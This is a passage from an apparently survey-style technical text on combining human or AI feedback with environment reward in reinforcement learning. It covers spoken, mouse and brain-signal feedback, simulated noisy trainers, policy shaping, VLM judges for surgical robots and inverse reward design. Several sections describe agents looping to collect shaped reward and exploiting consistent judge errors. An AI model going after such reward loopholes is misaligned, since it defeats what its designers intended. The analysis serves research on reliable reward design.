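People can also give live feedback by speaking instead of pressing buttons. In *Dynamic Reward Shaping* (2010), Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and a co-author had a user talk to a robot while it performed a task, and the program turned the spoken comments into extra reward. Learning was faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the feedback was fairly noisy. Morales (2011) lists speech recognition errors as a new difficulty with this approach, since they add to the speaker's own mistakes.

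Tenorio-Gonzalez and Morales also claim that the agent still converges if most of the extra rewards in each state are consistent with the goal. In the corridor, every reward from the trainer was consistent with the goal and the agent still looped, so this condition cannot be sufficient if the rewards go on forever. However, Morales describes the feedback as a temporary change to the reward. An agent that keeps exploring can recover once the person stops talking, for the same reason that fading out the human weight works.

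A person may also have to operate a machine while teaching it, as the user of an artificial limb would. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, studied this with 13 people and a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to learn to bend its left elbow in time with its right. Participants wore an armband that read muscle signals from one forearm, and the robot used these signals to choose its movements. With the other hand, participants pressed keys to give a reward of +1 or a punishment of −0.5, which the program added to the environment reward.

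Each person also did the two jobs separately. The agents learned the task in every condition, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants tended to give less feedback when they also had to control the robot, especially while its arm was changing position, but the difference in total feedback was not significant. Several said it was hard to concentrate on both jobs.

The environment reward left little for the participants to teach. It came at every step, and the penalty grew with the size of the error, so the reward always indicated how far off the agent was. Mathewson and Pilarski note that human feedback improved learning significantly in their earlier work, where the penalty was the same for every error.

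### Adding live feedback to deep reinforcement learning

All these agents worked with a few hand-chosen variables. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks that can learn directly from images. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, brought live feedback to this setting with 50 participants, most of whom would have had no reason to know how the algorithm worked, as none had any training in it. GUIDE combines the signals in the simplest possible way. At each step, the agent learns from

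r = r_human + r_environment.

Participants expressed approval by moving the mouse up and down in a window, which gave the program a value between −1 and 1 at every step. A continuous signal like this avoids much of the difficulty of working out which action a button press refers to. The program assumed a fixed delay between an action and the feedback on it, one second in two tasks and two seconds in the third.

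In Find Treasure, the agent had to search a maze and could see only the parts it had explored. In Hide-and-Seek, it had to catch another agent that ran away. Both tasks gave +10 for success and −1 for every step, and an episode of Find Treasure lasted at most 15 seconds. The remaining task was a bowling game. While a person gave feedback, a neural network learned to predict that feedback. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network supplied the human part of the reward for another ten minutes.

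In the two maze tasks, the agents clearly outperformed DDPG, the standard algorithm on which GUIDE is built. Agents trained with feedback from the 15 participants who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests had success rates up to 30% higher than DDPG's, and they reached its level in half the time. The participants took these tests before training, so Zhang and colleagues did not pick the group by how well its agents performed. The average over all 50 participants was also well above DDPG's. In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well.

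The cognitive tests were meant to explain why some people trained better agents than others. Zhang and colleagues report a significant correlation between test rank and agent performance, but they print the coefficient as 7.522. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the size of this relationship is unknown.

The second baseline was a modernised version of TAMER. GUIDE's average success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher. Unlike GUIDE, the TAMER version used discrete feedback, ignored the environment reward and did not look ahead, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

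### Why addition worked in the mazes

Simple addition is reward shaping, which did worst of the four methods in the sequential experiments and collapsed in the live Mountain Car test. The reward values explain much of the difference. In the mazes, every step gives a reward of −1 and human feedback can add at most 1, so a step that doesn't reach the target earns at most 0 in total. The agent therefore can't accumulate positive reward by moving in a loop, even if the trainer praises every step. In Mountain Car, it could, because human feedback had a weight of 10.

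The human feedback also supplied information that the environment reward lacked. Until the agent finds the treasure, every step earns −1, whether the agent is searching a new corridor or standing in a corner, but a person can immediately tell the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the maze the agents uncovered. After two minutes of feedback, the agents trained by the 15 high scorers were exploring faster than DDPG agents, though the two groups later converged to a similar rate. As in the elbow task, people had less to add in bowling, where the score arrives after every roll.

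These results don't overturn the earlier ranking, because Zhang and colleagues did not test action biasing or control sharing. The results show that adding the two rewards can work when the human reward is small enough and the environment reward gives little information along the way. The experiments covered only 20 minutes of learning. The predicted human reward never faded, so the agents are not guaranteed to eventually reach the best policy under the environment reward.

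Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with a reward that experts had written by hand. Agents received it for exploring while the target was out of sight and for getting closer once the target was visible. The researchers regarded these agents' performance as an upper bound on what human feedback could achieve, and the agents that the high scorers trained came close to it.

### Comparing moments instead of scoring them

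The network that replaces the person learns from feedback whose standard may change. Early in training, a person may approve of any attempt to search, then later expect the agent to find something. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the recorded feedback of the same 50 people to address this problem. They plotted similar stretches of behaviour close together and found that one participant had scored similar stretches very differently. Some of this inconsistency may be random error rather than a change over time.

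Their method converts scores into comparisons. The program takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and compares every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, it records no preference. It then trains a reward model r so that the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

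Suppose a trainer at first gives 0.6 for searching and 0.2 for standing still, and later gives 0.1 and −0.3. The trainer prefers searching throughout. But if the agent mostly stood still early on and mostly searched later, a model that averages the scores will predict about 0.2 for standing still and 0.1 for searching. Comparing only scores given within five seconds of each other avoids this error, because the trainer's standard has little time to change.

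However, the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. Values of 1 and 0 give the same probability, 73%, as values of 11 and 10. In a maze where each step gives a reward of −1 and the treasure gives 10, adding 10 or 11 per step would make it best to wander forever. Anyone who adds such a model to an environment reward therefore has to set the model's zero point separately.

Ji and Chen started from agents saved when people stopped giving feedback, so they tested only the second half of GUIDE. Their new models worked better than GUIDE's original ones when the feedback was high-quality. In another version, models trained on different people voted on each comparison, and a final model learned from the result. This worked well across the full range of participants, and in the harder tasks its agents beat those trained with the experts' hand-written reward.

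Voting removes whatever most people don't share, which includes preferences as well as errors. If fifty owners train vacuum cleaners and only one has a child asleep in the nursery, the vote will favour the short route.

### Error signals from brain recordings

A person can give feedback through brain signals alone. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. Two studies from one group at Korea University used these responses to train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. A neural network, the decoder, estimated the probability p that the brain signal indicated an error, and the program converted p into a reward.

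*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used 1 − p as the human reward and combined it with an environment reward for success and a penalty for collisions. Late in training, agents with only the environment reward never succeeded. Agents that also received the decoded signals succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 54% for agents with a detailed hand-written reward. Of the three weights tested (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), 0.7 gave the best returns.

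A few months later, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the human reward to 0.5 − p, so that an uncertain decoder adds nothing. The total reward was

r = r_environment + α(0.5 − p).

The table gives the results for each weight.

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (environment reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
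| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

This time, the best weight was 0.3, and at 0.5 the agents did worse than without human feedback. The two reward formulas differ only by a constant, so at the same weight a detected error lowers the reward by the same amount in both. The best weight therefore differed even between two similar tasks from one group. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high weight amplifies decoder errors and makes the arm too cautious, citing the low number of collisions at 0.5. But the collision counts vary so widely between trials, with standard deviations of 9 to 16, that this difference may be due to chance.

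The constant can affect what the arm learns, for the same reason that a trainer's general encouragement can. Under the earlier formula, a completely uncertain decoder gives +0.5 at every step. If success ends the episode, this rewards the arm for taking longer to succeed.

In the earlier study, the decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most of the 12 people whose recordings it used. Reward shaping can average out random errors at this rate, as it did with the simulated trainer that was right only 51% of the time. This may be why recordings that were decoded less accurately still helped in both studies.

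Neither study had a person watching the simulated arm. While the arm was learning, the program replayed recordings from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot. Kim and colleagues say that this preserved the timing of live use, but a recording cannot react to what the arm has just done. The replayed signals can indicate which moves were wrong only if the program selects recordings of responses to errors when the arm makes an error. In that case, the judgment comes from a programmed rule, and the recordings add realistic noise. The results are therefore evidence that an agent can learn from a signal this noisy, but they don't show that a person's brain would provide useful signals while watching an arm make hundreds of thousands of moves.

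## Experiments with simulated trainers who make known errors

In the brain-signal studies, the researchers knew roughly how often the decoder was wrong, but nobody knows this about a person who gives reward by pressing a button. The person's mistakes, delays and silences also vary together. Many researchers therefore replace the person with a program, often called an oracle, that has access to the right answers. They can make it give wrong answers, late answers or none at all, at whatever rate they choose, and measure how much this harms learning. Because a program doesn't get tired, the best-known study of this kind could repeat each condition 500 times, whereas Knox and Stone could manage only three live runs per condition.

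### Labels as evidence about the best action

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tested Advise, which treats feedback as labels on actions. They assume that the trainer knows the right label but that noise sometimes changes it before it reaches the agent, so each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others.

Suppose an action has received n₊ "right" labels and n₋ "wrong" ones. If the action is good, the probability of those labels is C^n₊ × (1 − C)^n₋. If it is bad, the probability is (1 − C)^n₊ × C^n₋. Dividing the first by the second gives

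[C / (1 − C)]^Δ, where Δ = n₊ − n₋.

Only the net count of labels, Δ, matters. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the probability that it is good is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), the formula for Advise given earlier.

This formula treats each action separately. Griffith and colleagues add the assumption that the trainer has a single best action in mind for each state, so criticism of one action counts in favour of the others. The probability that action a is the best one is then proportional to

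C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over all other actions).

The agent multiplies this probability by the one its own learning gives to the action, then rescales the result. To get the second probability, the program stores a bell curve for every action value instead of a single number. It repeatedly draws a value from each curve and counts how often each action has the highest value.

Take the robot vacuum cleaner in the bedroom. Its own experience gives a probability of 0.9 that the nursery door is the best choice and 0.1 that the kitchen door is, and C is 0.8. The owner labels the nursery door "wrong" once. On the owner's evidence alone, the probabilities are now 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the combined probability for the nursery is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. A second "wrong" label lowers it to 0.36. Each of these labels divides the odds of the nursery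 door by four. (With the formula that treats actions separately, the figures would be 0.78 and 0.51, because criticism of the nursery door would leave the kitchen door at 0.5.)

When an agent treats feedback as a label that marks a move as good or bad, the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward the feedback is worth. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that labels also make the trainer's job easier. The trainer only has to call a move bad if it causes a problem. If the agent instead added feedback up as reward, the trainer's criticism of that move would have to outweigh all the later praise for repairing the problem.

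### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

C measures how often a trainer is wrong, but not whether the trainer repeats the same errors. Suppose two trainers are each right 80% of the time. The first makes errors at random, while the second is always right in four situations out of five and always wrong in the fifth. With one label per situation, they are equally useful. With 15 labels per situation, the majority of the first trainer's labels is right 99.6% of the time, while the second trainer's majority is still right in only 80% of situations.

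Advise becomes more confident in both cases. After ten "wrong" labels for the nursery door, the odds against it have grown by a factor of about a million, so the robot will probably avoid the nursery unless its own experience makes it more than 99.9999% certain that route is best. The algorithm doesn't reduce the weight of the labels over time, so an owner who keeps giving them can keep the robot out as long as they add up faster than the robot's own certainty grows. This is the right outcome if a child is asleep in the nursery, but if the owner is wrong about the distance, the robot may take the longer route permanently.

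Griffith and colleagues argue that, given enough time, a learner will identify the optimal policy from the labels for any C other than 0.5, but this is true only for the first owner, not the second.

Later simulations have mostly used random errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the agent learned more slowly as random ratings replaced a larger share of the true ones. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the simulated error usually shifts a rating to a neighbouring value. According to the paper, this may understate real human error, such as misclicks.

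### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues used two small video games. In one, Pac-Man had to eat two food pellets on a 5 by 5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In the other, a frog had to cross a 4 by 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning gave +500, dying −500 and each step −1. A person first marked the best move in every state, and the oracle based its labels on these marks.

The table compares Advise with three older methods, all built on the same learner. Each cell gives the score for Pac-Man and then for Frogger. A score of 0 means that the agent earned as much over 300 episodes as the learner did without a trainer. Other scores show the difference from that baseline, relative to the most the agent could have earned.

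| Simulated trainer | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every move, always correct | 0.58, 0.16 | 0.34, 0.07 | 0.54, 0.11 | **0.77**, **0.45** |
| Labels 10% of moves, always correct | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.14, 0.03 | **0.21**, **0.16** |
| Labels 50% of moves, 80% correct | **0.25**, 0.09 | −0.18, 0.01 | 0.17, 0.05 | 0.13, **0.22** |
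| Labels every move, 55% correct | −0.33, **0.05** | −2.87, −0.32 | −0.47, 0.00 | **−0.01**, 0.02 |

Advise has the highest score in six of the eight comparisons, although some of the differences in Frogger are smaller than the spread between runs. In the last row, where the trainer was barely better than chance, control sharing greatly lowered the score in Pac-Man, while Advise hardly lowered it at all.

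Advise did no harm in the last row, but it did no good either. At C = 0.55, the program needs about 150 labels on one action in one state to become 95% sure that the action is good, compared with about four at C = 0.8. Advise was safe because it mostly ignored the trainer, which it could do because Griffith and colleagues had supplied the true value of C. The other methods kept the settings that had worked best with a perfect trainer. In a separate Pac-Man test with the 55% trainer, the best weight for action biasing was zero, which would have given the same protection.

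A designer rarely knows C, the probability that the trainer's feedback is right, exactly. When the simulated trainer was right 80% of the time, setting C to 55% wasted nearly all the feedback, while setting it to 100% made learning slightly faster. Griffith and colleagues still advise against a large overestimate, because it can lead to a bad policy when feedback is rare.

Advise has a clearer advantage on larger tasks. On a 6 by 6 Frogger grid with four cars and more than 33,000 states, it still helped, but the other three methods had almost no effect. The weight they gave to human feedback faded at a rate chosen for the small grid, so it was gone before the agent had learned much. Reward shaping also had the same problem as in the corridor. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in endless loops if a label was worth more than 1 point, and in Pac-Man it moved back and forth between two cells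 until the ghost chased it away.

All the errors in these tests were independent, as Advise assumes. Advise also assumes that only one move is best, so where several were equally good, Griffith and colleagues changed the environment reward by taking 10 points off all but one.

### Human teachers against an oracle

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man and marked moves as correct or bad. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences between the resulting agents could come only from the feedback. The agents then played 1,000 games each with a fixed set of labels and C set to 0.7. The program used the formula that treats each action separately. The table gives the average scores on two boards.

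| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected human teachers to do worse than the oracle. The oracle compared each move with one policy that always won and criticised any move that differed, even if it would also have won, whereas human teachers approved of several good strategies.

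This was an accidental test of a trainer with a consistent error, since the oracle labeled the same good moves as bad every time. Its feedback still helped because its label was right when only one move would escape the ghost. The error was mild, as an agent that always followed the oracle's feedback would have won every game. An oracle that was consistently wrong about the ghost could have done far more harm.

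People gave no label for about 30% of the moves, so Cederborg and colleagues also compared different ways of interpreting silence. Agents learned faster when the program counted silence as approval, even when the teachers had been told that it meant disapproval. This may be due more to the videos than to the people. Most of the moves in the videos were better than random ones, and artificial labels that approved every move also beat labels that condemned every move. The stated margins of error, less than 6 points for every group of people, are probably too small, because the calculation treats 30 runs with one person's labels as 30 independent results.

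Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

### Feedback that arrives late or stops

Feedback can also become wrong before it reaches the agent's learning program. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated trainers who gave only +1 or −1, often reacted late, sometimes failed to react and eventually left. Feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1.

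These delays can make correct feedback misleading. Suppose an agent in the corridor walks back and forth, and its program credits each reaction to the latest move. A reaction that is one step late is then credited to the opposite move. The trainer has made no mistakes, but 60% of the agent's feedback is wrong, and collecting more of it only strengthens the wrong conclusion. Arakawa and colleagues found that feedback could make learning worse if the program ignored the delay. Their program credited each reaction to several recent moves, treating delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely, which was inaccurate but good enough.

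The rest of the method is action biasing with neural networks. One network, a deep Q-network (DQN), learns action values from the environment reward, and another learns to predict the feedback. The agent takes the action with the highest

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a),

where α_q and α_h are weights and α_h fades to zero.

The tasks were an 8 by 8 maze, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every step, and a 5 by 5 grid in which a taxi had to pick up and deliver a passenger. Arakawa and colleagues report that DQN-TAMER learned faster and ended up performing better than a DQN alone, a DQN with the feedback added to its reward, and Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a neural network. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a later review, describes the improvement as slight. In a separate demonstration, a camera read a person's facial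 expressions as feedback for a small robot car in a maze.

The simulated trainer in the maze also had a consistent error that its designers did not set out to study. It approved of any move that reduced the distance to the goal measured along the grid lines, ignoring walls. If the goal is straight ahead behind a wall, the agent has to step sideways, and this trainer punishes that step every time. The fading weight lets the agent recover, as it does with explicit shaping under bad advice, but it also removes the trainer's valid objections to the environment reward. The 2021 review gives other reasons to doubt that such a rule resembles a person: people praise too much, respond to how the agent usually behaves, and change their standards.

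### Adding a bonus only where the model is confident

In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) tried to keep wrong predictions of human feedback out of the reward. Their trainer was a real person, so the error rate is unknown. The trainer watched recordings of two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing, and marked moves and situations as good, bad or "not sure".

A neural network with ten output branches learned to predict these marks, with each branch trained on a different random sample of them. If the agent made the move that the branches together rated best, and their predictions differed little, the program added 0.2 to the environment reward. It added another 0.1 if the agent reached a situation that the branches confidently predicted to be good.

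The results were strong for 2020. The FRESH agents averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert, while Double DQN, a standard algorithm, reached 70.5. In Skiing they matched the human expert's score of about −4,400. However, Deep TAMER had already scored about 180 in Bowling without using the environment reward, so most of the gain in Bowling probably came from the person's feedback rather than from how FRESH combined the two signals.

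The confidence test seems to have done little for the feedback on moves. The best setting kept about 97% of the predictions about moves and 85% of those about situations, and a stricter setting for moves made the agent worse. The measure was also rather arbitrary, because the program identified each move by a number and measured the spread of the numbers the branches chose. It therefore treated a split between moves 1 and 4 as more doubtful than a split between moves 1 and 2.

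Disagreement between branches can indicate that the network has seen too few examples of a situation, but not that the person was wrong, because all ten branches learn from the same person. If the trainer always marks a bad move as good, the branches will agree, and the agent will get the bonus every time. Xiao and colleagues also kept the size of the bonus constant, so nothing guarantees that the environment reward will eventually correct the mistake. To stop the agent from collecting bonuses in one place, they added a penalty for moves that barely changed the screen.

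### Directions instead of verdicts

*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses directional feedback, such as "more to the left", which, unlike a "wrong" label, indicates how the agent should change its action. A neural network learns from this feedback how far to adjust an action, and the program applies the adjustment repeatedly until the action hardly changes.

In the first use of the method, the network guides exploration. It adjusts the agent's actions in every second episode and stops after a set number of episodes, while the agent learns action values from the environment reward as usual. The tests used a simulated billiards game, with a reward of 1 for each ball pocketed, and a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal, with +10 for arriving and −10 for a collision. Trained programs or planning programs supplied the hints. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 hints shortened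 training by about a third, and approval or disapproval needed five times as many labels for the same effect. The walking robot learned almost nothing without guidance, but 350 to 500 hints were enough for it to learn.

None of the oracles was designed to make errors. A consistent error should do limited harm here, because the guidance is temporary and affects only which experiences the agent collects.

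In the second use, the network keeps adjusting a finished policy after training. An error then persists until someone collects new hints. Schiavi and colleagues came closest to showing the consequences when they moved the walking robot to a building with doorways and narrow corridors. The table gives the results when the program could turn the robot's chosen direction by any amount.

| Source of adjustments | Reached the goal | Collided |
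|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 4% |
| Network that had learned from hints | 61% | 21% |
| Oracle directly | 93% | 3% |

The oracle's advice was good, but the network had learned it badly and made the robot perform worse. Limiting each adjustment to 60 degrees reduced the harm, leaving the robot at 65%, but it also limited the oracle to 73%. Such a cap limits the harm from any error, repeated or random, but also blocks large, correct adjustments.

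The same permanence is useful when the hints express something that the environment reward leaves out. Schiavi and colleagues used about 500 hints to teach the robot to pass obstacles on one side, which the environment did not reward. It did so 96% of the time, up from 48%, and still reached the goal in 83% of attempts, compared with 80% before. An owner would need a lasting correction like this to keep a robot vacuum cleaner out of the nursery.

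### Estimating how reliable a trainer is

Griffith and colleagues suggested that a program might estimate C while it interacts with the trainer. Several later methods try to detect or correct unreliable feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) reviews some of them. It reports that CANDERE-COACH, a 2024 method, filters approvals and disapprovals before the agent learns from them, and that it remained effective under substantial noise. Other methods use known error rates to correct the reward. The 2026 paper applies this idea to a vision model that judges whether an agent has finished a computer task.

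Such a correction needs two numbers. Let p be the probability that the judge approves a failure, and q the probability that it rejects a success. If v is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the program can use the reward

(v − p) / (1 − p − q).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, an approval becomes 1.29 and a rejection becomes −0.14. A real success then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a failure earns 0, the same rewards a judge who made no mistakes would give.

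The correction works only if the error rates are the same everywhere. If the judge always approves one particular failure, such as a form that looks submitted but isn't, the agent earns 1.29 for that failure and an average of 1 for a real success. Without the correction, the failure and an approved success would both earn 1, so the correction makes the repeated error more attractive.

To estimate a trainer's reliability, a program has to compare the trainer's labels with something. If it compares them with one another, a trainer who always repeats the same mistake appears perfectly reliable. An owner protecting a sleeping child appears unreliable if the program compares the labels with the environment reward, because the two conflict. The agreement-based weight in the soccer and Tetris experiments has the same weakness. Test cases whose right answers are known independently would avoid both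 problems, but only for the situations those cases cover.

### A vision-language model as the trainer

When another AI model supplies the feedback, the errors come from that model rather than from an experimenter's settings or a person. Liuchen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation*, used GPT-5.4 as a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge recorded attempts at five simulated surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle or inserting a shunt. The environment gave a reward only for success, so an attempt that lifted the needle and then dropped it received the same reward as one that never touched it.

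For each attempt, the model received seven images and output the furthest stage the robot reached (such as grasping or lifting), when the robot first reached it, and a confidence score. If the confidence was at least 0.7, the program added reward to the recorded steps around that moment. The agent then learned from a mix of these recordings and its own new attempts, and the new attempts earned only the environment reward.

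After training, the agents succeeded in 75.2% of attempts on average, compared with 88.6% when the simulator supplied the true stages for the same recordings. The model's errors therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points. Researchers can seldom make this comparison when the trainer is human. Success also depended on the quality of the recordings, which came mainly from a controller trained with a detailed hand-written reward. In a separate test with recordings of random movement, average success was only 33.7%.

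The model named exactly the right stage in only 33% to 58% of recordings, depending on the task, but it was within one stage in 73% to 91%. The confidence test accepted 88% to 97% of the model's answers, so in every task at least about 30% of answers were both wrong and accepted. Learning still worked, probably because an answer that is one stage off gives partial credit to an attempt that made some progress. On a real robot arm, agents trained this way picked up a block in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 for agents whose recordings the model had scored image by image.

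Some of the model's errors in Liuchen and colleagues' study were clearly not random, although they did not test a model that was wrong on purpose. The model had the most trouble identifying the exact stage in the shunt task, where the final position is largely hidden from view. The recordings make up 60% of every training batch until the end, so their influence doesn't fade. If the camera's view doesn't show whether the shunt is in place, more recordings from the same angle will lead to the same mistake.

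## Theory and tests in which the environment reward is the faulty signal

Most of these simulations compared the trainer's feedback with a reward or policy that the researchers assumed was correct. But the environment reward may omit something people care about, such as the sleeping child. In that case, fading out the human signal brings the mistake back.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. A designer usually tests the reward in the situations they have in mind and keeps it if the robot behaves well. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but weak evidence of what they want in others.

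### The written reward as evidence

Let w̃ be the reward the designer wrote and w a candidate for the reward the designer intended. The model assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(k × G),

where G is the return, measured by w, of a robot that follows w̃ in the designer's test environment. The number k sets how reliably the designer picks a good reward. At k = 0, the designer picks at random. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate.

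Suppose the vacuum cleaner's designer could choose between two rewards, one that sends the robot through the nursery and one that sends it through the kitchen, and chose the first. The designer may care only about speed, or may also count waking a child as a loss of 10. These two possible goals each start with a probability of 50%, and k is 1.

If there was no child in the test house, the nursery route is worth 8 and the kitchen route 6.2 under both candidates. Either kind of designer would write the nursery reward with a probability of 86%, so observing that reward leaves both candidates at 50%. If a child was asleep in the nursery during the tests, the nursery route is worth −2 to a designer who cares about the child. Such a designer would almost never write the nursery reward, so the probability that the designer cares about the child falls to about 0.03%.

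The calculation must compare the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written. A realistic task has far too many of these, and the program would have to solve a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first samples a limited number of alternatives. The second runs the robot on the written reward in the test environment, treats the result as k expert demonstrations, and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

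### Planning with an uncertain reward

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make a robot careful. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising the expected reward is the same as maximising the average of the candidate rewards. Suppose the tests took place in a house without children, and the robot now finds a child in the nursery. If its program assigns equal probability to −10, 0 and +10 as the value of waking a child, the average is 0, and the robot goes through the nursery as if the written reward were complete.

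The robot in the tests instead planned for the worst candidate. The nursery route is then worth −2 and the kitchen route 6.2, so a vacuum cleaner that planned this way would take the kitchen route.

The tests took place in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tried out the reward on maps of dirt and grass. The final maps were 5% lava, which the reward didn't cover. Robots that treated the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted drove into lava less often than robots that followed it literally.

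In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed during the designer's tests but disagreed about lava, which looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. The literal robot could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed, because a reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in the tests.

In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. Caution still helped, but all the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

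This caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold. The method also assumes that designers make independent errors, but a real designer may overlook the same kind of thing every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer more questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) is part of the research on choosing informative ones.

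### Averaging and guarding against the worst case

A trainer's feedback is another source of evidence, but it may conflict with the reward function a programmer wrote. Suppose an agent has one reward function from the programmer and another learned from the trainer, and can choose among three options.

| Option | Written reward | Trainer's reward | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | −4 | **4** | −4 |
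| b | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| c | −4 | 12 | **4** | −4 |

Equal averaging picks a or c, and guarding against the worst case picks b.

Averaging assumes that the agent knows how likely each reward is to be right, and that a point is worth the same in both. If the trainer's numbers were ten times as large, the average for c would be 58, and the trainer's reward alone would determine the choice. Changing the probabilities can make the agent favour a or c, but never b, because the better of a and c always averages at least 4.

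The worst-case rule works without probabilities, but it requires a common zero point. If the programmer adds 10 to every written reward, the averages all rise by 5 and their order stays the same. But the worst cases become −4, 3 and 6, so the agent now picks c. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose a zero point for this reason. They tried three, and the one that worked best gave a reward of 0 to the robot's average behaviour in the designer's tests.

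Choosing b also assumes that each decision must be acceptable on its own. If the agent tossed a coin between a and c, its expected reward would be 4 under both reward functions, which is better than b, but either outcome would get −4 under one of the functions.

If the agent could first find out which reward was right, it could get 12 in either case. So it may be better to keep both a and c available and ask which reward is right than to choose b.

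### Merging two conflicting reward functions

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider an agent that can ask later but must do something useful now. In their example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake, so at least one method of inferring her preferences must give a confident but wrong answer.

The standard approach is to multiply the evidence from both sources, but this relies on a correct model of each source's errors. If the program assumes bell-shaped errors of a fixed size, the result centres on the average of the two rewards and is equally confident however far apart they are. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to become less certain when its sources conflict. They give four criteria for a merged distribution over reward functions:

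- It should include every reward that takes each of its weights from one source or the other, since each source may be right about some features and wrong about others.
- It should include the trade-offs between the two sources. Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually booked the cheapest. The cheapest costs $1 and takes 9 hours, and the shortest costs $9 and takes 1 hour. She might prefer one for $2 that takes 5 hours.
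- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the merged rewards should too. A robot doesn't need to ask whether to wash dishes with soap if both sources imply that it should.
- The behaviours that the two sources favour should be about equally likely, so that a source doesn't win merely by using larger numbers.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines two reward functions by mixing the behaviour they produce, rather than by adding the rewards together. It draws a random share, say 30%, and simulates a set of runs in which 30% come from an agent that follows the first reward and 70% from an agent that follows the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this with new shares produces a distribution over rewards.

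With the three options in the table, the simulated runs would contain a and c but almost never b. An agent following any reward in the distribution would therefore choose some mixture of a and c.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, measured by the true reward, following any of the merged rewards is no worse than following the worse of the two original rewards. They call this the best possible bound of its kind, but it offers little protection if both sources are bad. MIRD also fails their first criterion. A variant, MIRD-IF, meets it by simulating agents for every combination of weights from the two sources. The computation grows quickly, because each conflicting weight doubles the number of combinations, and ten give 1,024.

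### The price of caution

The tests took place in a simulated kitchen. An agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it could not undo any of these steps. To keep its options open, it paid a penalty for the average loss an action would cause across the merged rewards:

Impact(s, a) = average of max(Q(s, wait) − Q(s, a), 0).

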